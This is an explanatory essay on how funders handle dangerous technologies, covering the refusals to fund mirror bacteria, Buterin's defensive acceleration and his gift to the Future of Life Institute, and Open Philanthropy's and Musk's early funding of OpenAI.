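"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," published in *Science*, proposed a narrow ban. In slides for the National Academies, the MBDF listed mirror molecules for medicine and ordinary synthetic cells as work that should continue, along with studies of the risk that don't bring mirror bacteria closer. Mirror molecules are already used in medicine. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one of these.

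Research between these permitted projects and a living mirror cell is harder to classify. The main dispute is over mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Adamala would not build them, because she thinks researchers would then be too close to making a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. He sees a fundamental gap between making molecules and making life, and prefers rules that cover all organisms with unnatural components.

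Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, doesn't want anyone to make mirror ribosomes, but he told Ireland he could accept them if nobody ever put one into an organism or synthetic cell. This compromise would preserve the medical benefits of Zhu's work, but it depends on everyone who later learns the technique keeping the same promise. The Singapore host suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. That seems more workable than a single cutoff, as long as somebody has the authority to stop a project before the last stage.

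Research that funders still permit can also shorten the time before someone could build mirror bacteria. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It contains no mirror molecules and isn't alive in the usual sense. But the skills needed to build ordinary synthetic cells are also useful for building mirror ones, so funding the first can help the second even when funders refuse to pay for mirror cells directly.

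### Scientists who think the alarm is premature

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the warning suggests. He told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He also questioned raising an alarm so long before anyone could make mirror bacteria. Other sceptics point out that some sugar chains in nature, including some on germs, come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognise both.

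Glass replies to Ellington that none of the authors could think of a countermeasure that would save the biosphere if they turned out to be right. Esvelt adds that nobody has seriously tried to refute the main hypothesis. His point would be stronger if anyone could test the hypothesis directly, but the only full test would be to create the organism.

Researchers can run smaller tests. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium. The evidence on immune systems is weaker, so Fady's centre has drawn up a list of questions, backed by grants, that researchers can study without getting closer to making a mirror bacterium. The NSF has awarded $400,000 to the University of New Mexico for work on mirror-image genetic material that should, among other things, clarify the threat. If these studies showed that immune systems cope well,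 funders could drop their refusal, having lost only a few years of research.

A ban on mirror bacteria alone would sacrifice little, but a ban on all mirror biology could delay useful drugs. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a moratorium in one country could encourage scientists to move to others.

GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes critics who say that scientists can look responsible by warning about a hypothetical organism while avoiding regulation of the gain-of-function research they already do. This was a fair concern in 2024, but the US policy of July 2026 restricts both gain-of-function research and work on mirror bacteria.

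### The contrast with gain-of-function research

In 2012 scientists agreed to a 60-day pause in some gain-of-function research on bird flu after two teams with US government funding found evidence that someone could make the H5N1 virus more transmissible. The government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, resumed in 2017 with case-by-case reviews, and suspended the dangerous ones again in May 2025 by executive order.

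The July 2026 policy replaced that suspension and the earlier federal rules. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the policy's two tiers. The government won't fund research that meets its definition of dangerous. Research that might meet the definition can be funded, but only after reviews by the institution, the funding agency and an independent body. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

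The dispute continues. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts argue that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. They believe that carefully controlled experiments teach people how to respond to dangerous viruses, so they see refusing to fund this research as a safety risk in itself.

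### Why agreement came more easily on mirror bacteria

Funders must have found it easier to agree not to pay for mirror bacteria because nobody had built one, so there were no laboratories to close. That can't be the whole explanation, since nobody had built one in 2019 either, and the NSF was funding attempts then.

Another factor is that few careers depended on making mirror cells. Most people who had worked towards them could carry on with ordinary synthetic cells or mirror molecules, as Adamala did. Gain-of-function researchers, by contrast, have specialised laboratories and years of training to lose.

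The benefits were also easy to replace. The best practical reason to make a mirror cell was to produce mirror molecules in bulk, but Szostak told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that better chemical synthesis had made this unnecessary. The other motive he named was the challenge of making one. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar point by comparing mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for large-scale excavation.

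The argument over mirror ribosomes is some evidence that careers and benefits matter most to whether people agree. The people in the debate know the same science, and no one is known to have built a working mirror cell. They mostly agree about mirror bacteria, which have few uses, but disagree about mirror ribosomes, which might make drugs and which some laboratories want to develop. If people agreed about mirror bacteria just because no one has made them yet, they should agree about mirror ribosomes too.

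A mirror organism is also easier to define than a dangerous experiment. Reviewers can tell whether a project aims to make a mirror organism, but they often have to guess whether changing a virus will make it more harmful.

Funders could refuse to pay for mirror bacteria only because scientists had first analyzed the risk. The 1992 warning had little effect for three decades, and no company or agency had much reason to pay immunologists to study an organism that didn't exist. Open Philanthropy's most valuable contribution was probably to fund this analysis early, which cost more than the refusals. Someone else might have funded it eventually, but perhaps after more laboratories had come to depend on work toward mirror bacteria.

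### Whether private money could undo the agreement

The US ban covers only federal money. The training organisation CITI Program points out that the government would need a new law to stop privately funded work. However, the 2025 executive order also called for a strategy on research without federal support. The policy still has some indirect effect at universities, because institutions that take federal money must also monitor certain privately funded research. It has little effect on private laboratories that take no federal money.

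For now, the main protection against mirror bacteria is the cost of making them. By the technical report's estimate, making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The NSF's grants came to about a thousandth of that. Few donors could afford the full cost, and a company would have little hope of earning the money back. But if the cost halved every three years, a hypothetical rate, it would fall to about $120 million after 15 years, which many rich people could afford. The UN advisory board has noted that progress on mirror molecules could make the work cheaper, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that very capable AI could greatly shorten the time needed.

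A voluntary refusal becomes less reliable as the number of possible funders grows, because any one of them can break it. Suppose each possible funder has an independent 5% chance of deciding that the fears are exaggerated and paying for the work. With three such funders, the chance that at least one pays is about 14%. With 20, it is 64%, even though each is just as cautious. An offset like the one in Coefficient Giving's metascience grants would not help much either, because no amount of protective spending is known to be enough once the organism is loose.

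Funders have tried to make safety checks routine. Signatories of NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to reviewing the biological risks of projects before funding them and to checking on researchers afterwards. This makes foundations less likely to pay for dangerous work through carelessness, but it does nothing about a donor who knows the warnings and rejects them.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) worry about people like that donor. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the same title, they expect that some scientists may go ahead because they doubt the danger, believe they can contain it or want a weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China on shared restraint and start now on laws and treaties, which take years. They think waiting for a clear sign of danger would be a mistake because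 the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible.

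## Funding only the technologies that protect

Funders could agree not to pay for mirror bacteria because reviewers can recognise a project that aims to make them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses more on choosing which technologies to build. He wants to speed up those that protect people and discourage those that mainly help attackers, an approach he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration. He has put a good deal of his own money into it, and also gave hundreds of millions of dollars to an AI safety group whose political campaigns he now partly opposes.

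### What d/acc means

Buterin proposed the idea in a November 2023 essay, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technology. Buterin agreed that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it hurts people. Even the world wars caused only brief dips in the last century's rise in life expectancy. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could surpass human minds. He also thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed.

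The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explained why he wants all of these together. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, everyone gets better weapons, and sooner or later someone takes power by offering protection. If people build defences but put them under central control, the controllers may become the danger. For example, he thinks governments may have caused the covid-19 pandemic by funding gain-of-function research. If people slow everything down for safety, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

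He sorts protective technologies into four groups:

- Biological defence includes air filters, early detection of outbreaks, cheap tests, and vaccines that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray.
- Physical defence is mostly infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he values anything that lets people live without distant suppliers.
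- Cyber defence includes secure chips, hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are.
- Information defence helps people judge what is true when they disagree about who is misleading whom. His favourite example is Community Notes on X, which shows corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

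Buterin also argues that easy defence makes free government more likely, because people who can protect themselves don't need a strong ruler. He points to Switzerland and to the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped small communities stay independent. These examples are suggestive, but North Korea is also mountainous and is a dictatorship.

### Why profit does not choose them

Many defences, such as pandemic prevention, are public goods. When a café owner pays for an air filter, most of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would have infected, so too few cafés buy one. Buterin notes that solar panels became cheap because governments and researchers worked on them for decades to protect the climate, and that markets alone would not have achieved this.

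Decentralisation makes the problem worse. A company can charge for a vaccine if it controls the recipe, but Buterin wants the recipe to be public so that anyone can check it and make the vaccine. He admits that this hinders many business models. His approach to defence therefore needs more charitable funding than one that allowed patents, and the technology might reach people later if donors don't give enough.

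Some defensive technologies can attract investors. 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Buterin by promoting a defensive acceleration programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. A donor who follows Buterin's approach should look for defences that such investors turn down.

He has also worked on ways for a community to choose what to fund without a central committee. Under quadratic funding, people make small donations and a matching pool tops them up, so that a project with donations c₁, c₂ and so on receives in total:

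F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If 100 people give $1 each, a project receives $10,000, provided the pool is large enough. If one person gives $100, it receives $100. The formula rewards broad support but gives people no way to oppose a project. Buterin observed that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He once persuaded Gitcoin, a platform that uses the method, to let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated it. Their reaction is awkward for d/acc, because funding only protective technology requires someone to reject other projects.

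Quadratic funding can also become a popularity contest. In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the models that best match the jurors' judgments are given the most weight. This could identify useful software that few people have heard of, but the jurors would still have to know whether a project helps attackers.

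### What Buterin has paid for

Much of the money came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created as a joke and named after a breed of dog. Its creators sent Buterin about half of all the coins to attract attention. In May 2021, while the price was high, he gave large amounts away. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) valued his gift to an Indian relief fund at $1.2 billion.

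| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief | Covid relief and medical research in India | $1.2 billion on paper |
| Future of Life Institute | Reducing large-scale risks | $665.8 million on paper, about $500 million in cash |
| Methuselah Foundation | Research on ageing | about $330 million on paper |
| Balvi | Open-source defences against airborne disease | $100 million, which CryptoRelief sent back to Buterin in 2022 |
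| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI safety research | about $4 million |

The paper values overstate what the charities could spend, because the price fell as soon as people expected large sales. By October 2021 CryptoRelief had collected about $430 million from all its donors and spent $36 million of it.

Balvi is the clearest example of d/acc in practice. It pays for vaccines, tests, masks, ventilation and research on long covid, and it requires the projects to be open source. Its grants include $15 million to the University of California, San Diego, for research on airborne disease, and $4 million to the University of New South Wales for EPIWATCH, which scans news reports and other public data for signs of epidemics. In his sequel, Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that indoor air matters. Neither shows how many infections Balvi has prevented,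 so it is hard to compare Balvi with other health charities.

### The theory behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. A funder who accepts this can't prevent a dangerous invention forever, but may be able to influence which other technologies exist when it arrives. Bostrom therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others.

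Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the principle in a 2022 paper. They separate technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and divide the second group by how they reduce it. A safety technology, such as better containment in a virus laboratory, makes a risky technology less dangerous. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk. A defensive technology, such as an air filter that protects against an engineered virus, limits the harm that another technology can do.

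These differences matter to a donor because each kind of protection depends on different people. A safety technology helps only if the people running the risky project adopt it, and a substitute helps only if it is good enough for users to switch to. A defensive technology can work even against someone who ignores the rules, which is why it appeals to Buterin.

Bostrom's principle and d/acc can recommend different policies. A world agency that banned dangerous research and watched every laboratory might satisfy Bostrom's principle, but Buterin would reject it for concentrating power. In his sequel, Buterin quotes a scenario from a later Bostrom paper in which everyone wears a tag that uploads encrypted video for machines to examine. Bostrom used the scenario to illustrate how much surveillance might be necessary if technology made mass destruction easy.

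Drawing on Clancy's example of a dangerous decade, funders can test a grant by asking whether it brings the defence forward by more years than the threat.

### Testing pathogen detection

Wastewater monitoring does well on this test. Technicians collect sewage, extract the genetic material and read all of it, instead of looking only for known germs. Software then searches for sequences that are becoming more common and look as if they come from a pathogen. The method can find an unknown virus, including one that spreads before people feel ill.

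Earlier monitoring helps because infections grow exponentially. If they double every three days and monitoring reveals the outbreak 15 days sooner, officials learn of it five doublings earlier, when a thirty-second as many people have caught it. Early warning helps only if people respond. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends because filters have already cleaned much of the air and 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a test shows they should. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and the filters reduce this to 1.5, the outbreak shrinks once the other precautions prevent more than a third of the remaining infections. With 60% of people taking part, the precautions must prevent a little over half of the infections among them.

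Protective and harmful uses share tools further back in the supply chain. A person engineering a virus can check the work with the same cheap sequencing machines that made this monitoring practical. When monitoring finds a dangerous virus, publishing its sequence helps vaccine designers but could also help someone make copies of the virus. Buterin himself warned in 2023 that a person could order a custom genetic sequence and receive it within five days.

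How much a donation helps attackers as well as defenders depends on which part of the system it pays for. Funding sewage sampling adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do, because the machines it uses are already on sale. Making those machines ten times cheaper would speed up both attackers and defenders, and it is harder to say by how much. The least certain case is local vaccine production, one of Buterin's favourite projects, because it would spread some of the skills and equipment for making biological products to many more places.

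Tools that protect software can also help attackers. Berger and Oehlsen mention Theorem, a start-up that uses AI for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software works as intended. This favours defence because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. But a failed proof can reveal an input that breaks the program, which an attacker could exploit. Defenders have the advantage if developers run the check before release, but for the billions of lines of code already in use, the advantage goes to whoever runs it first. A grant for verification can also advance AI capabilities, as can the training environments that the Institute for Progress proposed.

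### Whether knowledge has a direction

Nielsen, whose example of quantum mechanics Berger and Oehlsen used, argues that deep understanding is inherently dual use. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fund only protective basic science, because research at that stage has no separate uses to choose between.

Nielsen also worries about technologies that look protective. Buterin hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people keep up with AI by joining their minds more closely to it. Nielsen accepts that these interfaces might help against an AI system that escapes control, but warns that they could create new ways for people to do harm. He thinks the most important factor is how much power a technology gives, whether a person or an AI uses it. Someone with the aims of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction, would be more dangerous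 with an enhanced mind.

Nielsen gives a good reply in his own essay, which is that whether a discovery can ruin humanity depends partly on what people have already built. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to an immune one, and long-range nuclear missiles would have been less dangerous if an effective shield had come first. So even if knowledge has no direction, the order in which people apply it can still matter. Nielsen adds that some dangers might defeat every defence, such as self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. He sees no protection against those except avoiding that line of research, as funders have tried to do with mirror bacteria.

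### Whether funders can predict the effects

A related objection is that nobody knows early enough whether a technology will do more to protect or to harm. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. The researchers, in Australia, were trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice. Later work produced a virus that killed even vaccinated animals. A reviewer of the original proposal would probably have classed it as pest control.

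Buterin answers that "defence" is like "freedom", a useful idea even though people argue about its limits. That is reasonable, but a funder also needs to know how many grants would be hard to classify. Sandbrink and his co-authors have a better answer, that the principle works best for well-understood risks and technologies that are close to use. An air filter is much easier to classify than a new theory of cell biology, so funders could apply the principle to products and use other safeguards for basic research.

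Funders also don't have to be right every time. Suppose a correct choice shortens the dangerous period by *G* and a mistake lengthens it by *L*. If the funder is right with probability *p*, its grants help on average when:

p > L / (G + L)

If a mistake does as much harm as a good choice does good, a funder only has to be right slightly more than half the time to do more good than harm. If each mistake does three times as much harm, the funder has to be right more than 75% of the time. That seems achievable for ventilation or wastewater monitoring, but for brain-computer interfaces it would be hard to defend any particular estimate of how often the funder would be right.

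### When there may not be time

Buterin wrote in 2025 that the best criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They said his programme would make sense if powerful AI were 50 years away. But if it might arrive in three years, with superintelligence three years after that, they argued that people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, because the defences would not be ready.

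He largely accepted this. He prefers legal liability for people who use AI and for companies that build it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and does great harm with it, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers.

If that wasn't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Chips for industrial AI would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all such machines or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin calls this a stopgap because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. The plan also fits badly with his distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could stop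 every large AI computer in the world by refusing to sign.

### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

By Buterin's own account, funding protective technologies may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 safety grants with Musk's money, came to a similar conclusion and went much further. Buterin had funded most of the institute's work.

Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported that the institute had only $2.4 million at the start of 2021. Its spokesman put the final value of Buterin's coins at $665.8 million. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, Buterin has said he expected that the institute could sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, but it got about $500 million.

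The accounts are consistent with his figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record $537.1 million in net assets at the start of 2022. That year the institute lost $150.8 million on investments and gave $372.7 million to other charitable organisations, which left it with $11.6 million. The spokesman told Bordelon that most of the money had gone to nonprofits that manage assets and to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the original owner can recommend grants. The institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) show net assets of only $4.3 million, but the institute says that funds it treats as an endowment covered the gap between its income and spending that year, so its balance sheet gives little idea of how much money it can draw on.

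In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The institute also called for governments to license AI development and lobbied for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

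This was a change of emphasis, although the institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years before the gift. It spent only $180,000 on lobbying Congress directly in 2023, about 1% of its expenses, and US law limits its lobbying to $1 million a year. Its open letters and public campaigns mostly fall outside that limit, and they probably had more influence.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that licences and limits on open models could protect the leading companies from competition. The institute's spokesman replied that its efforts were tiny compared with what large technology companies spend fighting regulation.

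### What Buterin says about it now

People often linked Buterin to the institute's campaigns, and on 13 March 2026 he responded in a post on X. He wrote that in 2021 the institute had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work on peace and helping people find the truth. He thought it had since moved to political and cultural campaigning. He feared that heavily funded, coordinated political action could unintentionally produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile".

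Buterin's main example was biosecurity. The institute wanted AI models and DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous requests, but he thinks people will find ways around such controls. He worries that when the controls fail, their supporters will demand a ban on open-source AI and then help one trusted company dominate the world. He is right that safeguards fail, but a funder can pay for screening and air filters without supporting a monopoly.

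Buterin also complained that regulations often exempt national security agencies, which may be the source of the danger, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy*. He still praised some of the institute's work, including its research on preventing AI from concentrating power and a declaration on keeping people in charge of AI. Buterin has proposed his own way to pause AI, so the two sides disagree mostly about when to use such powers and who should hold them.

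### What an unrestricted gift gives up

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes the gift as "large and unconditional", so Buterin had no right to object when the plan changed. He seems to accept this. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports his view that a donation neither endorses a group's policies nor gives the donor a say in them. People still held him responsible for the institute's policies, and the institute had also named its fellowships for AI safety researchers after him.

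Buterin could have kept more control over the gift by setting conditions, as he did with Balvi's open-source rule. He might have limited it to the work in the 2021 plan or paid it in stages. A cap would have been the most useful condition because the coins' price was so uncertain. If the institute had kept the first $25 million and Buterin had decided later what to do with the rest, he would have kept control of about 95% of the eventual $500 million. But the coins could have lost most of their value while lawyers wrote the agreement, and a small gift with no conditions may have seemed reasonable when he expected it to raise $25 million at most.

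Conditions would also have had a drawback for safety. Nobody writing a plan in 2021 knew that ChatGPT would appear the following year, and money tied to that plan might not have been available for the institute's response. Buterin's views on slowing AI changed between his 2023 essay and its sequel. A donor who fixes the purpose of a gift assumes that today's judgement will still be good in five years. Leaving the purpose open avoids that assumption but relies on the recipient's judgement. Paying in yearly stages would have let both sides change their minds as AI rapidly changed.

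## Grants for safe AI that helped to build AI

Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a fortune without conditions, so he had no say when its plans changed. Four years earlier, in March 2017, Open Philanthropy had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to make a leading AI developer more careful, but critics think it helped start the race it was worried about.

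### The price of a seat at OpenAI

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead because it wanted a partnership. It knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, so an unrestricted grant would probably pay for some of that too. It thought that the money might do some good by itself but that the case for the grant depended on influence.

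Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, the few laboratories at the frontier would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most likely to be at the frontier. Close involvement with one of them could make safety research more respectable, create jobs for people who wanted to do it, and show Open Philanthropy which projects were worth supporting. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to respond to events rather than bet on one line of research.

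The forecast that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important was very good. But while a grant to an important lab can do more good than a grant to an obscure one, speeding up an important lab also does more harm.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories were in the lead, so two of the people it relied on worked for the recipient, though it also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. The disclosure let readers take the conflict into account, but a second opinion from someone without friends at OpenAI would have been a better safeguard.

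### How the seat was lost

Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three years of funding ended. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned in the autumn of 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. In 2017, the same family tie had been a reason to worry that he was too close to OpenAI.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. The funder no longer had its own director on the board, but it had a sympathetic former employee there. Other directors left too. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises press reports that the remaining members argued for over a year, partly about replacements, while the board shrank to six.

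On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members, including Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss him, left the board.

The charity's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not use it successfully when opposed by the staff and investors, many of whom stood to gain from the company's growth. Karnofsky, as one of eight directors in 2020, had been in an even weaker position. A single seat gives a funder a chance to persuade people and access to information, though the information can be poor. Toner later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

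### Whether the grant sped up AI

Critics say the grant gave OpenAI both money and the approval of a respected safety funder. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was roughly a fifth of the donations to OpenAI's charity, based on figures OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI wrote that the charity had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch, of which $30 million is 3%, but much of that money never arrived.

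Defenders point out that OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. One defender who reviewed messages from the time concluded that, without the grant, OpenAI would probably have turned to commercial investors sooner, or its original donors would have given more. On this view, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure by helping it last longer as a charity.

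The critics' best reply is that AI research is unpredictable and money buys more attempts. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to attract a very large investor. With $105 million from other donors, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 65%

Another $30 million raises it to about 74%, but the grant adds nothing if other donors would have filled the gap. Although the 1% is invented, the example shows that the two sides can't agree because they have different views about how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money.

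If OpenAI could easily have found $30 million elsewhere, as the defence holds, the money would also have given Open Philanthropy little leverage over OpenAI's plans. Karnofsky would still have had a vote and a chance to persuade his colleagues.

The grant's implied approval of OpenAI may have mattered more than the money. Many people who worried about AI went to work at OpenAI, and some worked on capabilities. One supporter of the grant guessed that such people had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and acknowledged that others thought the effect was smaller. The grant was responsible for only some of those careers. But if it encouraged even a few talented researchers to join, their work could easily have had a larger effect than anything OpenAI bought with the $30 million.

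Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, which he considered a real drawback. He thought a different company in OpenAI's place would probably have cared less about the risks, and that the grant was largely a way to take part in early decisions. His account is plausible, but he was describing his own influence.

Supporters thought they had better evidence in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. But the promise covered four years, and if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be only 1.25% of the total by the end. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that management had no intention of giving his team the promised resources. In any case, OpenAI made the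 promise nearly two years after Karnofsky left.

### What evidence could settle it

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review its partnership with OpenAI informally each year and more deeply after three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leader and whether the two still agreed about risk. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the answers.

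Showing that Karnofsky changed OpenAI's plans would require comparing them before and after he objected. Board minutes, successive drafts or the recollections of a director who had disagreed with him could make that possible. Two decisions would be especially useful to examine, the 2018 charter and the 2019 restructuring. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. In the restructuring, it created a company for investors and left the charity in control. Karnofsky was on the board for both, but no public evidence shows what he contributed.

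Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind would also help in judging Karnofsky's influence. DeepMind built up a safety team in the same years without a grant or a director from Open Philanthropy, so OpenAI might have built one without them too. Amodei and Christiano already cared about safety and were at OpenAI before Karnofsky joined its board. If the share of staff working on safety grew at OpenAI but stayed flat at DeepMind, that would be some evidence of his influence, though not proof.

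The possible harm is a little easier to study. OpenAI's budgets and its correspondence with other donors would show how soon it would have run short of money without the grant, and who else was ready to fund it. Directors have a duty to keep some of this confidential, and people connected with the grant have reportedly said that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing its benefits. That may be true, but outsiders still have to take the main benefit of a $30 million grant on trust.

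### Musk's two gifts

Musk also funded AI safety research before he funded AI development. In January 2015, he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and most of it went to researchers outside the leading companies. That December, he founded OpenAI with Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. He gave it about $38 million, according to a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw. Most of this was quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. His lawyer has put the total at about $45 million.

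OpenAI's founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI. They agreed that safety should be an essential requirement and that the technology should be used for the good of the world. Musk's second gift therefore had much the same motive as his first, but a very different effect. The grants to academics could produce safety research without making any company faster, whereas the gift to OpenAI paid for a laboratory to compete with Google. That could reduce the danger only if the new laboratory proved more careful than Google or held Google back.

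By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Messages that lawyers collected for the trial show that they disagreed strongly about how to fund it instead. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to prefer a company attached to the charity, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". In September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit, because otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money for a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

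Brockman was less sure in private. In November he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a company that pursues both profit and a public mission. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be wrong. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the notes could be read to suggest an intention to deceive. They could also have been written by someone who hadn't made up his mind.

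Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about 26 times as much as Musk ever gave. More than a year earlier, when Altman described another commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

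### The lawsuit and the appeal

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, when he already owned a competing AI company, xAI. He accused OpenAI of breaking a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use a gift for the donor's intended purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer said Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". The judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial, but later decided that a jury should hear the main claims.

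Musk's side argued at trial that OpenAI was like a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions. They also said the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The founders had started a charity because they didn't want to leave AGI to Google, and OpenAI now said it needed investors to compete with Google.

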